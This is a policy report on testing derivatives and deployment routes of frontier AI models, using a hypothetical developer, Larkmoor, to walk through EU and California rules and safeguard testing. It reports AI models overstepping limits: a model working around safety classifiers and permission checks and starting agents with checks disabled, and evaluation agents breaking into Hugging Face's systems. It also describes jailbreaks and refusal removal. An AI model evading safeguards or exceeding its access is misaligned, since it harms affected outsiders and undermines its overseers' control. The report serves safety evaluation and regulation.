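Governments tested Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, before the weights were public. Moonshot released the model on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. On 23 July, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reported that the model completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in The Last Ones, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the most capable US models. Kimi K3 completed all 32 steps in one of ten attempts, which is consistent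 with a true success rate from under 1% to about 45%.

These results show how quickly a marginal baseline can change. A developer comparing its model with the best open-weight one would have used a baseline of 11 steps in June and 17 by the end of July. Neither institute reported fine-tuning Kimi K3 for attacks, so a modified version might do better.

The joint assessment does not mention any worst-case tests by Moonshot, and AISI's account of V4-Pro does not mention any by DeepSeek. Neither was a review of what the companies had published, so this is weak evidence that they ran none. Someone assessing either model should look in its technical report for tests of an adversarially fine-tuned version, the attacker's assumed budget, and the models used for comparison.

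### Which derivatives a developer can track

Once Wren is public, Larkmoor can look for modified versions that people share openly. A non-exhaustive search found no current count of the derivatives of any major 2026 model. Casper and colleagues report that people have fine-tuned "thousands" of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards. That figure includes less capable models and leaves out any that people keep private. Download figures do not show how many derivatives exist, since one person can download a model many times and most users may never change it.

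Larkmoor could find many public derivatives of Wren by searching Hugging Face for models that name it as their source. Some uploaders will not name it, but researchers can sometimes work out a model's ancestry by comparing its weights with those of other models. A developer can also build an identifying mark into the weights before release. Marks that only change how the model chooses its words are less useful because users can turn them off. None of these methods reveals privately run copies, although misuse of similar hosted models may suggest what people are doing with those copies.

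Testing every public derivative would be impractical, so Larkmoor should test those most likely to change its conclusions. It could start with the most downloaded version with refusals removed, the strongest versions trained on biology or cybersecurity, and any merged model that does unexpectedly well on ordinary benchmarks. An exact copy under another name doesn't need a new test.

Suppose the most dangerous version of Wren that Larkmoor made before release completed 5 of 20 simulated attacks, and a public derivative completes 12. Larkmoor probably underestimated the worst case, and it should reassess Wren regardless of the legal duties of the firm that made the derivative. Larkmoor cannot recall the model, but it can ask hosting sites to remove the derivative, warn defenders of likely targets, and use the stronger training method when it tests its next open-weight model.

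## Who tests a model built on another company's model

Larkmoor can find a dangerous derivative of Wren only after someone has published it. The firm that makes the derivative knows what data it used and could test the model before release. EU law seldom requires such tests, because the firm's duties depend mainly on how much computation it uses to modify Wren.

### The EU's one-third test

The European Commission treats a downstream modifier as a provider only if it changes the model significantly, and its indicator of a significant change is the use of more than a third of the original training computation. Training Wren took 3×10^25 FLOP, so the threshold is 10^25 FLOP. Suppose a firm called Tarn fine-tunes Wren on customer-service records with 10^23 FLOP, one hundredth of the threshold. If chips rent for $2 an hour and each performs 4×10^14 useful operations per second, the fine-tune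 would cost about $140,000, and reaching the threshold would cost about $14 million.

The Commission chose a fraction instead of a fixed number because training on the same data takes more computation when the model is larger. It accepts that few modifications may meet the criterion today, but expects the number to grow as firms spend more on modifying models.

Tarn may not know how much computation Wren took. If Larkmoor has not told it and Tarn cannot estimate the figure, the Commission uses a third of the threshold for the original model's legal class instead:

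| What Tarn knows | Line | Tarn's 10^23 FLOP fine-tune |
|---|---|---|
| Wren took 3×10^25 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 1% of the line |
| Only that Wren has systemic risk | About 3.3×10^24 FLOP | 3% of the line |
| Only that Wren is a general-purpose model without systemic risk | About 3.3×10^22 FLOP | Three times the line |

If a firm modifying Wren doesn't know Wren's figure, the line falls to a third of what it would otherwise be. A firm that added 5×10^24 FLOP would therefore become a provider if Larkmoor kept the figure secret, but not if Larkmoor published it. Lark's line would fall thirtyfold, from 10^26 FLOP to the same 3.3×10^24. The last row of the table would apply if Larkmoor had persuaded the Commission that Wren was no longer among the most advanced models. Tarn's modest fine-tune would then make Tarn a provider, but only of an ordinary general-purpose model.

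The Commission allows an error of 30% in estimates of training computation, so if the estimate for Wren is 3×10^25 FLOP, the line could be anywhere between 0.7×10^25 and 1.3×10^25. A firm planning to use close to 10^25 FLOP should ask Larkmoor for the exact figure. It should also count the computation it uses to generate private training data, including data it later discards, because the Commission counts this for models with systemic risk.

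### What a modifier has to do

A firm that crosses the threshold by modifying a model without systemic risk has duties only for its modification, and none of them involves testing for dangerous capabilities. It must document its changes, apply a copyright policy to the new training data and publish a summary of that data. If it is based outside the EU, it must also appoint a representative there.

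Crossing the threshold has larger consequences for Wren, because the Commission presumes that a modified version of a systemic-risk model also has systemic risk. The modifier must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that it will meet the criterion, which may be before training starts. It must also evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft.

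The European Commission says in its *General FAQ* that a modifier's duties are limited to documenting the modification. The guidelines do not apply that limit to the systemic-risk duties. Applying it there would make little sense, since a fine-tune is dangerous only in combination with the model it changes.

Under a second trigger in the Commission's 2025 consultation draft, a modifier would have become a provider if its work took the combined computation past 10^25 FLOP for the first time. Hacker and Holweg supported this trigger in *The regulation of fine-tuning* because it would have stopped companies from avoiding systemic-risk duties by dividing the training between them.

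The final guidelines omit that trigger from the section on modifiers. If a firm adds 2.5×10^24 FLOP to a model that took 8×10^24, the total passes the systemic-risk threshold of 10^25 FLOP, but the firm has added only 31% and does not become a provider. If it adds 3×10^24, or 37.5%, it becomes a provider. It must then count the computation used to produce the original weights, which puts its model over the systemic-risk threshold.

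Small modifications can also add up. If three firms in turn each add 9×10^24 FLOP to Wren, together they use almost as much computation as Larkmoor did. But none uses more than a third of Wren's original computation, so perhaps none will have to test the result.

A firm can become a model's provider without changing the model. If Larkmoor clearly rules out all distribution and use of Wren in the EU, and Tarn still sells a product containing Wren there, Tarn takes Larkmoor's place as provider. The limit on modifiers' duties would not apply to Tarn, because it has not modified Wren. Tarn would have to assess Wren's systemic risk, perhaps without Larkmoor's records.

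Larkmoor could not easily use this rule for an open-weight model. A licence that excluded the EU would hardly be "clear and unequivocal" if Larkmoor also invited people in the EU to download the weights.

Hacker and Holweg argue that putting a company's own name on someone else's model should also make that company the provider, as it already does under the Act for high-risk systems. On their view, Tarn would take on the provider's duties if it sold unmodified Wren as "Tarn-GPT", but not if it chose a name that didn't suggest it had helped develop the model. The guidelines contain no such rule for general-purpose models, so they are arguing by analogy with the rule for high-risk systems.

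### Is a third of the computation the right line?

The strongest argument for the threshold is that it gives developers certainty. Tarn can work out before training whether it will become a provider, without needing staff who can run biology or hacking tests. The Commission says the high threshold lets most developers build on existing models without an excessive burden. Most of them do work like Tarn's customer-service project, for which a full risk assessment would achieve little.

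The Commission also reasons that the original provider cannot reasonably foresee how a modification above the one-third threshold will change the systemic risk. This implies that Larkmoor should foresee the effects of smaller modifications and cover them in its own assessment. The worst-case tests that Larkmoor runs before publishing Wren are therefore also the main check on later modifications by firms like Tarn.

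Those tests may not cover every modification that a firm can make without legally becoming a provider. For gpt-oss, OpenAI assumed an attacker with a computing budget of at least $1 million. At the prices above, $1 million buys about 7×10^23 FLOP. If Larkmoor tested Wren against that budget, an outside firm could spend up to 14 times as much without becoming a provider, and perhaps neither company would test the result.

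Computation is also a poor measure of danger. Suppose Wren has 200 billion parameters and someone trains it on 500 recorded cyberattacks of 30,000 tokens each, going through them three times. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token:

6 × (2×10^11) × (500 × 30,000 × 3) ≈ 5×10^19 FLOP

The legal threshold is nearly 200,000 times higher. Yet a similar number of recorded runs clearly improved Qwen3's hacking scores, while OpenAI's cyber training barely improved gpt-oss. A regulator could not have predicted from the amount of computation alone which of the two models would improve.

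Hacker and Holweg add that a very small fine-tune can cause "emergent misalignment", an unexpected change in a model's behaviour well beyond the task it was trained on. Their evidence for this comes entirely from other researchers' experiments. They also point out that some changes, such as removing a filter or connecting a model to a collection of sensitive documents, use no training computation.

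### Tests based on risk and behaviour

The most cautious alternative would treat every fine-tune as significant until tests showed that it had not materially changed the risk. Hacker and Holweg think this best fits the Act's focus on risk, but accept that many small firms could not run such tests.

They prefer to keep the one-third line and add "consequence scanning", in which the firm works through who could suffer harm from the modified model and how. If the scan reveals a major risk, the firm becomes a provider however little computation it used. The table applies both tests to invented changes to Wren:

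| Change to Wren | Computation | Provider under the one-third test? | Provider with consequence scanning? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on customer-service records | 10^23 FLOP | No | Probably not |
| Fine-tuning on 500 recorded cyberattacks | 5×10^19 FLOP | No | Yes |
| Search across a company's ordinary archive | None | No | No |
| Further training on legal texts | 1.2×10^25 FLOP | Yes | Yes, unless extensive evidence shows otherwise |

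The one-third test alone would flag the model trained on legal texts and miss the one trained on attacks. Consequence scanning catches the second model, but the firm that performs the scan is also the one that would take on the duties. Hacker and Holweg advise companies to arrange their affairs to avoid the systemic-risk rules, and a company could easily skew a self-assessment that no outsider checks. An honest firm could also miss a risk. A company that fine-tuned Wren to find software flaws for defenders might not notice how much better the model had become at exploiting them.

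Regulators could instead look directly at how much a model's behaviour has changed, as outside experts proposed to the Commission's Joint Research Centre, but nobody has settled how large a change should count.

**Joint testing.** Hacker and Holweg also recommend running the same tests on the original and modified models and comparing the results. A problem that appears in both comes from the original, while one that appears only in the modified model comes from the modification. They suggest that developers voluntarily deposit unmodified copies of their models in a repository so that others can make this comparison later.

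The comparison can mislead if refusals hide what the original can do. Suppose Wren refuses to write attack code, and Tarn's version writes it. Tarn may have trained the model to write attack code, or it may only have removed the refusals. To find out which, Tarn should compare its model with a version of Wren that does not refuse. The answer matters to both firms, because if Tarn only removed the refusals, Larkmoor's own capability tests should already have found the ability.

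A repository would suit Wren, since anyone can already download it, but depositing Lark's weights in one would create another place they could be stolen from. Hacker and Holweg propose letting a developer show evidence to a neutral third party instead. Larkmoor could also test a customer's modified version itself and send the customer the results.

Hacker and Holweg argue that a firm that substantially modifies a model becomes its "manufacturer" under the EU's revised Product Liability Directive, and so may have to pay for harm caused by defects. This liability gives an established company another reason to test, even below the one-third threshold. But it does little to deter someone who uploads a model anonymously, and a small firm could not pay for a catastrophe.

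A better rule would keep the one-third test for deciding who carries the full set of duties, but also require firms that train on biological, chemical or hacking data, or that remove refusals, to briefly compare the original and modified models. Running automated benchmarks would take such a firm days, and Tarn's customer-service fine-tune would usually be exempt. Hacker and Holweg's proposal for intermediate duties would go further by requiring a proportionate risk evaluation before release for every substantial modification, and a documented internal analysis for minor ones.

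### Fine-tuners under California law

California has no equivalent of the one-third test. The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) counts the original training run and any fine-tuning that "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model" towards its 10^26 threshold, but it covers only a person who "has used, or intends to use" that much computation. The wording leaves unclear whether a firm that fine-tunes someone else's model must count the computation used to train the original.

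On the narrower reading, only the computation that a firm itself used counts towards making it a frontier developer. A firm that adds 10^23 FLOP to Lark is therefore far below the threshold. *More on SB 53*, a post in the newsletter Out of Control written while the bill was pending, takes this view and points out that a company with more than $500 million in revenue could stay outside the law by licensing another company's model and customising it.

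The wider reading relies on the rule for counting computation, which includes Lark's original run in the modified model's total. On this reading, the firm that fine-tunes Lark has trained a model with slightly more than 3×10^26 FLOP. A reader of the newsletter objected, asking why the original run should not count for someone who fine-tunes. JD Supra's *California SB 53*, a compliance guide, advises companies to list all the foundation models they have "trained, fine-tuned, or modified" and estimate the cumulative computation. That is a sensible precaution for a company that cannot rule out the wider reading.

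The narrower reading fits the text better. If the original developer's computation always counted, the requirement that "the person has used" enough computation would add almost nothing. The legislature also wrote that it wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier, and the wider reading could cover every small business that fine-tunes a frontier model.

But the narrower reading leaves the same reporting gap when the companies are unrelated as when they are sister companies. If an outside firm trained Wren further with 8×10^25 FLOP, the total would pass 10^26 FLOP, yet neither that firm nor Larkmoor would have to report on the resulting model.

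Even the wider reading would not require most fine-tuners to test anything. Most of SB 53's requirements apply only to companies above both the computation and revenue thresholds (Carnegie Endowment, 2025).

Out of Control also raises the concern that Larkmoor might have to update its transparency report when someone else modifies its model. The enacted law requires the report when a company deploys a model, and Larkmoor does not deploy a version that someone else makes and publishes. The law is less clear about versions that customers fine-tune on Larkmoor's own service, because Larkmoor makes those versions available to customers. If one counts as "substantially modified", Larkmoor may have to report on it.

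The legislature could settle these questions. California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the law's definitions, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI with a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025).

SB 1047, an earlier California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, addressed fine-tuning explicitly. Under the June 2024 version, described in California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024), a firm that fine-tuned a covered model with at least 3×10^25 FLOP would have become the developer of a new covered model. A copy with less fine-tuning, or with new tools or fewer safeguards, would have remained a "covered model derivative" of the original.

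The original developer would have had to take reasonable steps to prevent those derivatives from causing critical harm. This would have made a company responsible for more models, but it would have placed a heavy burden on developers of open-weight models, who cannot control what others do with the weights. Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* notes that SB 53 does not make developers liable for what happens downstream.

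The table shows whether an outside firm would take on a developer's or provider's duties under each rule, assuming that Larkmoor had licensed Lark's weights to it:

| Computation added | EU one-third test | SB 53, narrower reading | SB 53, wider reading | SB 1047, June 2024 version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^23 FLOP to Lark | No: 0.03% of the original | No | Yes | No, but Larkmoor would have had duties for the derivative |
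| 5×10^25 FLOP to Lark | No: 17% | No | Yes | Yes |
| 8×10^25 FLOP to Wren | Yes: 267% | No | Yes | Unclear, because Wren alone was below the bill's threshold |

### What a reuser needs from the original developer

Whatever the law requires, a firm that builds on Wren can save work by relying on Larkmoor's results, but it may have trouble getting them. The EU Act requires two sets of documents from a model's provider. The first, the technical documentation, includes the testing process and evaluation results and goes to the AI Office and national authorities on request. The second goes to firms that build the model into their own products and covers matters such as intended tasks, technical requirements and the origin of the training data.

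The documents for these firms should help them understand the model's capabilities and limitations, so Larkmoor could include a summary of its dangerous-capability results, but the European Commission's list of the documents' contents does not mention evaluation results. A firm that only modifies Wren and republishes the weights may not qualify for the documents, because they are for firms that integrate the model into an AI system.

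If the Commission accepted that Wren lacked systemic risk, and Larkmoor released it free under an open licence, Larkmoor could be exempt from providing either set of documents. A modifier might then have neither test results nor the training figure, and so be subject to the much lower threshold of 3.3×10^22 FLOP.

Tarn should therefore ask for what it needs in a contract or, for an open-weight model, look for it in the published report before choosing the model:

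- the exact version that Larkmoor tested, with a way to confirm that Tarn has the same weights;
- the tools, token limits and elicitation that Larkmoor used, and whether refusals lowered the scores;
- results for each task, so that Tarn can run the same tests on its own version;
- the reason Larkmoor accepted each risk, including any safeguards on which that decision depends;
- the amount of computation that went into the original training;
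- notice of later changes, incidents and corrections to the results.

A company building on another's model can easily overlook why the original developer accepted a risk. If Larkmoor had accepted Lark's biology risk because of a filter on its own servers, a company running Lark elsewhere could rely on that conclusion only if it had an equally good filter. That company could still use the capability scores to decide how strong its filter had to be.

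Larkmoor may reasonably refuse to hand over dangerous test questions or detailed instructions for getting past its safeguards. In that case, it could run the tests on Tarn's version itself, or both firms could use an outside evaluator that already has access to the questions.

Under the European Commission's *Blue Guide* to EU product rules, a company that substantially modifies a product need not repeat tests on aspects that the change does not affect, as CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) explains. CERRE is a think tank whose members include Apple and Microsoft, and its paper concerns high-risk systems, not dangerous-capability tests. The principle is also useful for companies that reuse AI models, but it is harder to tell which aspects of a model a change has not affected. Customer-service training is unlikely to improve Wren's biology capabilities, so a short check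 might be enough for Tarn to keep Larkmoor's capability results. Tarn should test refusals again, because even harmless fine-tuning can weaken them.

The 2026 CyberForge experiments show the value of testing both versions, although they involved research models rather than a commercial product. After training on runs by OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini, the largest of Google's Gemma models scored far above the original Gemma on one set of security tasks and slightly above GPT-5.4-mini on another. Test results for either company's own model could not have replaced a test of the newly trained one.

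A reuser also has to watch for changes it did not make. CERRE gives the example of a vendor that replaces the general-purpose model inside a hiring tool with a newer version, which significantly changes the tool's accuracy. If Tarn built a security product on Lark through Larkmoor's API, the same kind of replacement could suddenly make the product better at attacking networks. Tarn should ask Larkmoor to keep the old version available until Tarn has compared the two.

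## Covering every deployment route, including internal use

Tarn uses Lark through Larkmoor's API, which lets Tarn's software send requests to the model on Larkmoor's servers. Other customers use the same weights in an app or buy access from a cloud company. Filters, tools and token limits can differ between these deployment routes.

Capability results carry over to a new deployment route if the weights are the same and the testers used tools and token limits at least as generous as that route's. Safeguard results carry over only if the new route has the same safeguards and gives attackers no more freedom to get around them.

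| Route | Weights | What can differ | What usually needs its own test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's app | Same | Safety instructions, built-in tools, response to a blocked request | Safeguards with the app's tools switched on |
| API | Same | Customers write the instructions, add tools and automate requests | Refusals and filters without the app's instructions |
| Cloud reseller | Usually the same, but sometimes quantised | Who runs the filters, stores the traffic and looks for misuse | Filters and monitoring that the reseller runs |
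| Fine-tuning service | Different for each customer | Refusals and specialist skills | Screening of training data, and a sample of the finished models |
| Access for vetted users | Same, unless the developer trains a special version | Fewer filters, stricter identity checks | Vetting, account security and the remaining filters |
| Government use | Usually the same | The developer may see little of what users do | Safeguards on the agency's own systems |
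| Internal use | Often a version with few refusals | Few filters, wide access to company systems, large computing budgets | Monitoring and access controls |

### One model with two levels of safeguards

Anthropic's June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 is a good example of sharing capability results between models while keeping safeguard results separate. The two models have the same weights, as do their successors, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. Fable 5 has extra classifiers, separate AI systems that check for risky requests in areas such as cybersecurity and biology.

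Anthropic measured cyber capability only on Mythos 5, with the safeguards off. In one test, Mythos 5 turned known crashes in the Firefox browser's JavaScript engine into working exploits in 221 of 250 attempts (88%), compared with 9% for Claude Opus 4.8. Fable 5's weights have the same ability. Anthropic published no separate cyber scores for Fable 5, because its classifiers consistently detected the tests and passed the work to Opus 4.8. The company concluded that Fable 5 gives an attacker no more help than Opus 4.8 does.

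That conclusion depends on the classifiers. On ExploitBench they flagged 407 of 410 attempts, but on average only after 27 of a possible 300 turns. Until then, the stronger model handled each attempt. Anthropic therefore also had to find out whether an attacker could avoid being flagged.

For most of these safeguard tests, Anthropic used tasks that its older models could usually complete, so that a failure would mean the safeguards had worked rather than that the task was too hard. An automated attacker got Fable 5 to complete 5% of a set of short tasks, compared with 57% for Opus 4.8 with its ordinary safeguards. AISI found a jailbreak for single cyber questions within a few hours. After about two more days, it could sometimes get Fable 5 to carry out several steps of an attack, but it could not reliably get the model to complete a whole one.

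Some of the other evidence is less direct. Several outside testers mostly attacked a version of Opus 4.8 with similar classifiers, not Fable 5. Part of the safeguard is a probe, which detects signs of an attack in a model's internal activity. Each model needs its own probe, so this part of the safeguard might work less well on Fable 5 than on Opus 4.8. Anthropic also ran a public competition on Opus 4.8, which drew about 100,000 attempts and produced no jailbreak that worked across most cyber tasks. But the participants had no API access and so could not automate their attacks heavily, which makes the competition weaker evidence about attackers who write software to try thousands of variations.

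### The developer's app and API

Even with the same weights and classifiers, a blocked request can have different results on different routes. In Anthropic's app, Opus 4.8 answers in place of Fable 5, and the user sees a notice. The API by default refuses the request and returns a reason category. A tester would therefore record some help on one route and none on the other. The category helps honest developers, but an attacker could also use it to learn which filter to work on.

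Anthropic also tested how Fable 5 responds to requests that break its usage policy. Fable 5 gave harmless responses to 96.9% of them through the API and 98.5% on claude.ai, where Anthropic adds a system prompt with safety instructions. The rate of harmful responses was about twice as high through the API (3.1% against 1.5%). Mythos 5 gave harmless responses to 97.1% through the API, so Fable 5's extra classifiers made no measurable difference there, probably because the test covers 16 policy areas and the classifiers cover only a few subjects.

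A system prompt can also hide a problem that remains on other deployment routes. Mythos 5 and Fable 5 responded worse than earlier models in some conversations about suicide and self-harm, and Anthropic largely dealt with this by changing claude.ai's system prompt. Apps that other companies build on the API do not automatically get that protection.

Larkmoor can save work by attacking the Lark assistant through the API first. If the safeguards hold there, they will probably hold in the app, which has the same filters and gives attackers less control. A short check of the app is then enough until Larkmoor adds something to the app that the API tests did not include, such as a code environment. Larkmoor should also date its results, since Anthropic calls its own Fable 5 results a snapshot and updates system prompts and classifiers on a different schedule from its models.

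### Cloud resellers

A model keeps its refusal training on every cloud platform, but the developer's monitoring may not cover them all. According to InfoQ (2026), Amazon's Bedrock service kept customers' traffic for Claude models before Fable 5 inside Amazon Web Services (AWS), and Anthropic never saw it. Anthropic therefore could not have searched that traffic for attacks spread over many harmless-looking requests.

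With Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic began requiring 30-day storage of all prompts and answers, whether customers bought access directly or through a cloud company. At launch, AWS told customers they had to let it share this data with Anthropic. By early November, AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* stated instead that AWS keeps the data and does not share it with model developers. By then, a safeguard assessment from June would have been wrong about who was watching for misuse.

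Google Cloud has a different arrangement, described in its *Google models not designated as "Google Frontier Models" or "Advanced AI"*. AWS offers a second route, Claude Platform on AWS, where Anthropic handles the data as it does for its own API.

| Route for Claude Fable 5 | Who holds the stored traffic | Who looks for misuse |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's API and Claude Platform on AWS | Anthropic | Anthropic |
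| Amazon Bedrock | AWS | AWS's automated checks; AWS staff may read flagged traffic |
| Google Cloud | Google Cloud, but customers must also share it with Anthropic | Automated tools run by Google and the developer; Google staff may assess flagged prompts |

On Microsoft's Foundry service, Anthropic runs the Claude models on infrastructure it manages, while Microsoft handles identity and billing, according to a May 2026 answer on Microsoft Learn. Microsoft also offers customers its own guardrails. When Larkmoor tests a model through a reseller, it should leave the reseller's guardrails off unless every customer must use them.

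Monitoring of OpenAI's models also depends on which cloud provider serves them. Google Cloud logs all prompts and responses for every version of GPT Astra, unless OpenAI approves an exemption. For most OpenAI models, AWS stores only the traffic that its classifiers flag. An attacker who split a harmful task into requests that each looked harmless would leave a full record on Google Cloud but perhaps none on AWS.

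Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* announced a system that will store monitoring data in cloud storage the customer controls. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* reports that the finished system should offer equivalent controls on every deployment route. Until it is ready, eligible customers can use Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 with no stored data, an exemption that can last until the end of 2026 on Bedrock. During that time, filters can still block individual requests from these customers, but nobody can search stored traffic for patterns across requests.

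Neither AWS nor Google Cloud says whether the filters that block requests immediately are the same as those on Anthropic's API or are updated at the same time. Larkmoor should ask its resellers both questions, then send the same known attacks through each route and compare what gets blocked. It can run this test alongside the small set of capability tasks that shows whether a cloud provider has quantised the model.

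### Customer fine-tuning services

A fine-tuning service produces a new model for every customer, so the developer cannot run full tests on each one. It can test the service instead. Suppose Larkmoor has 400 fine-tuning customers. It would check three things:

- **Data screening.** Larkmoor submits training files of its own, some harmless and some containing dangerous material, and counts how many of the dangerous ones its screening catches.
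- **Finished models.** It runs a short automated test of refusals and dangerous knowledge on each model before the customer can use it. Harmless training data can weaken refusals too, so screening the data is not enough.
- **Outputs in use.** It samples what the models write for customers and looks for dangerous help that the short test missed.

Larkmoor also wants to attack some of the finished models more thoroughly. If it picks 100 of the 400 at random and finds no serious weakness in any of them, it can be 95% confident that no more than ten of the 400 have one. Random sampling helps estimate how common a problem is, but to find the most dangerous models, Larkmoor should also pick ones that customers trained on biology or security data.

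The fine-tuned models still run on Larkmoor's servers, so its filters can check their prompts and answers. A filter that reads only text should work about as well as before. Fine-tuning may make a filter that reads the model's internal activity work less well, because it changes the weights that produce that activity. Larkmoor should test that kind of filter on several fine-tuned models, including the attack-trained version it made for its capability tests.

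### Restricted access for vetted users

Some developers remove filters for users whose identity and purpose they have checked. Anthropic's launch announcement describes two such groups. Cybersecurity partners get the model without the cyber safeguards. Selected biology researchers get it without the biology and chemistry safeguards, but with the cyber ones. Capability results apply to both groups, but each set of remaining filters needs its own test, for example to check that a biologist's account doesn't make it easier to get help with a cyberattack.

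The developer also has to test how it vets customers, because a model that passes every jailbreak test can still be dangerous if the wrong person gets access to the version without filters. The tests should check whether an impostor could get approval, whether a thief could use an approved customer's account, and whether anyone would notice a customer using the model for something other than the purpose they stated.

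Customers can also reach a restricted model through an ordinary product. Anthropic gives only vetted users direct access to Mythos 5.1, but the same model powers Claude Security, a product that scans code for flaws and suggests repairs and is open to all Claude Enterprise customers. Claude Security limits what they can ask for, so evaluators should test whether someone could steer it into writing an attack. Finding flaws is less of a concern, because everyone can already use Fable 5.1 to search source code for them.

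The public version of GPT-6 Astra refuses advanced cyber requests, according to OpenAI's announcement *GPT-6 Astra* (2026), and the company plans to offer less restrictive safeguards through a programme called Daybreak. If OpenAI changes only the filters, capability tests of Astra without refusals apply to both public and Daybreak users, as with Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The more specialised GPT-6 Cyber still needs its own tests, so the evidence needed for a customer with "restricted cyber access" may depend on which model they receive.

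### Government use

A government agency may use the ordinary API, or it may run a model on a closed network that the developer cannot see. When Anthropic assessed the risk that a misaligned model could influence government decisions, it considered monitoring only a weak protection, because it sees far less of how other organisations use its models than of how its own staff do. This limited visibility also makes it harder to design realistic tests before release.

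Anthropic relied more on its tests of the model's behaviour and on its expectation that governments will adopt AI cautiously and give it limited powers. Anthropic cannot make governments do this. If an agency gave the model access to more sensitive systems, the developer would have to revisit its assessment, but might not hear about the change. Larkmoor could use the contract to require the agency to report such changes, and could provide safeguard tests to run on the agency's network.

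California's SB 53 offers little help here, because its definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful activity of the federal government.

### Internal use

A model can harm outsiders before its developer releases it. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was running in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face's systems. METR, which investigated, reported that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part. A developer therefore needs safeguards around its tests as well as its products.

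**California.** The statute, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), places three main duties on a large frontier developer that uses its own frontier models:

- Its framework must describe how it reviews risk assessments and safeguards before deciding to use a model "extensively internally".
- The framework must also describe how it assesses and manages catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight.
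- It must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any such assessment every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that it chooses.

The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* describes the law as focusing on the deployment stage, so these duties are something of an exception. They are also fairly loose, since the law does not define "extensively" or prescribe any test. The summaries are exempt from public-records requests, so outsiders can read what a company promises in its framework but not its findings.

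Under SB 53, a company may not have to report an attack that starts in one of its tests. The law requires reports of "critical safety incidents", and most of the definition depends on death, injury or catastrophic harm. The definition also covers a model that deceives its developer to escape controls in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, unless this happens in a test designed to bring out that behaviour. A break-in that only exposed another company's data might fall outside this definition.

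The EU Code (Samwald et al.) requires a signatory's safety framework to take into account the models the signatory is developing or using, not just those it sells. Larkmoor should therefore include Lark helpful-only in its lighter tests, and run them before giving the model to a new team or connecting it to company systems.

A company that kept a separate model entirely for its own use might never have to do the full assessment required before a market release, although some internal uses count as placing a model on the market. Without that assessment, the lighter tests would be the main check, and the company would have to go further if they revealed a problem. Larkmoor cannot treat Lark helpful-only this way, because it is a version of Lark, which is already on sale.

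**What to test.** Developers often switch off filters against outside attackers when their own staff use a model, so monitoring and access controls matter more for internal use. Anthropic's monitoring of its staff's use caught rare cases of Mythos 5.1 working around safety classifiers or faulty permission checks. In very rare cases, the model started other agents with permission checks disabled. Together these made up fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions (the model's individual responses), and the model was trying to finish its user's task. That rate could still mean up to 100 cases per million completions, and it leaves out any that the monitoring missed. To estimate how many its own monitoring misses, Larkmoor could have staff stage forbidden actions without telling the monitoring team, then count how many the team finds.

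### Versions and routes at Larkmoor

Suppose Larkmoor now sells the Lark assistant and Lark Mini through its API and its two cloud resellers, and a government agency runs the assistant on a closed network. Cloud A sends requests through Larkmoor's filters and shares its logs with Larkmoor. Cloud B uses its own filters and doesn't share its logs. In the grid, "Test" means a combination needs its own safeguard test. "Check" means Larkmoor only has to confirm that the weights, filters and settings match those it has tested. A dash means Larkmoor doesn't offer the combination.

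| Version | App | API | Cloud A | Cloud B | Vetted access | Agency network | Internal use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lark assistant | Check | **Test** | Check | **Test** | – | **Test** | – |
| Lark for security | – | – | – | – | **Test** | – | – |
| Lark Mini | – | **Test** | Check | **Test** | – | – | – |
| Customer fine-tunes | – | **Test** the service and a sample | – | – | – | – | – |
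| Lark helpful-only | – | – | – | – | – | – | **Test** |

Eight of the 11 combinations need a safeguard test. Wren is not in the grid because anyone who downloads it can remove its safeguards. Mini needs its own tests, but Larkmoor can start with the attacks that got past each route's filters in the assistant's tests. If Cloud A switched to its own filters, it would need tests in place of its two checks.

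Most of these combinations need no new capability trials, since Larkmoor's tests of the helpful-only and attack-trained versions already give an upper limit. Internal use may be an exception. If the subsidiary can run hundreds of copies of Lark helpful-only for several days, it has far more computation than the testers used, and the copies can divide up the work. Larkmoor should either cap the subsidiary's use at the level it tested or repeat the tests at the larger scale.

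## Rules for product families and repeated changes in other sectors

Larkmoor's grid works only if one test result can stand for several versions of Lark. US regulators have long dealt with similar problems. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) certifies groups of cars after testing a few of them, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides which changes to a medical device need a new review. EPA also bars companies from avoiding a factory permit review by splitting one large project into several small ones.

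### How EPA certifies a group of cars

A carmaker may sell one engine in dozens of combinations of body, gearbox and equipment. To avoid testing them all, it first sorts its vehicles into durability groups. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Durability group determination*, part of the official collection of US agency rules, these are vehicles whose emission controls the maker expects to wear out in similar ways. The maker then divides each durability group into test groups. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Test group determination*, petrol or diesel cars in one test group must have:

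- engines of similar size, within 15% of the largest engine's displacement or 50 cubic inches, whichever is larger;
- the same number and arrangement of cylinders;
- the same emission standards, unless the maker certifies every car to the strictest standards that apply to any of them.

For electric cars, the maker groups vehicles by battery and motor instead.

Next, the maker picks the configuration it expects to come closest to exceeding the exhaust limits. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Emission data vehicle selection* requires the maker to consider every regulated exhaust pollutant and test procedure, and the effect of air conditioning. If a car in that configuration meets the standards, EPA can certify the whole group. Larkmoor used this bounding method for its capability tests.

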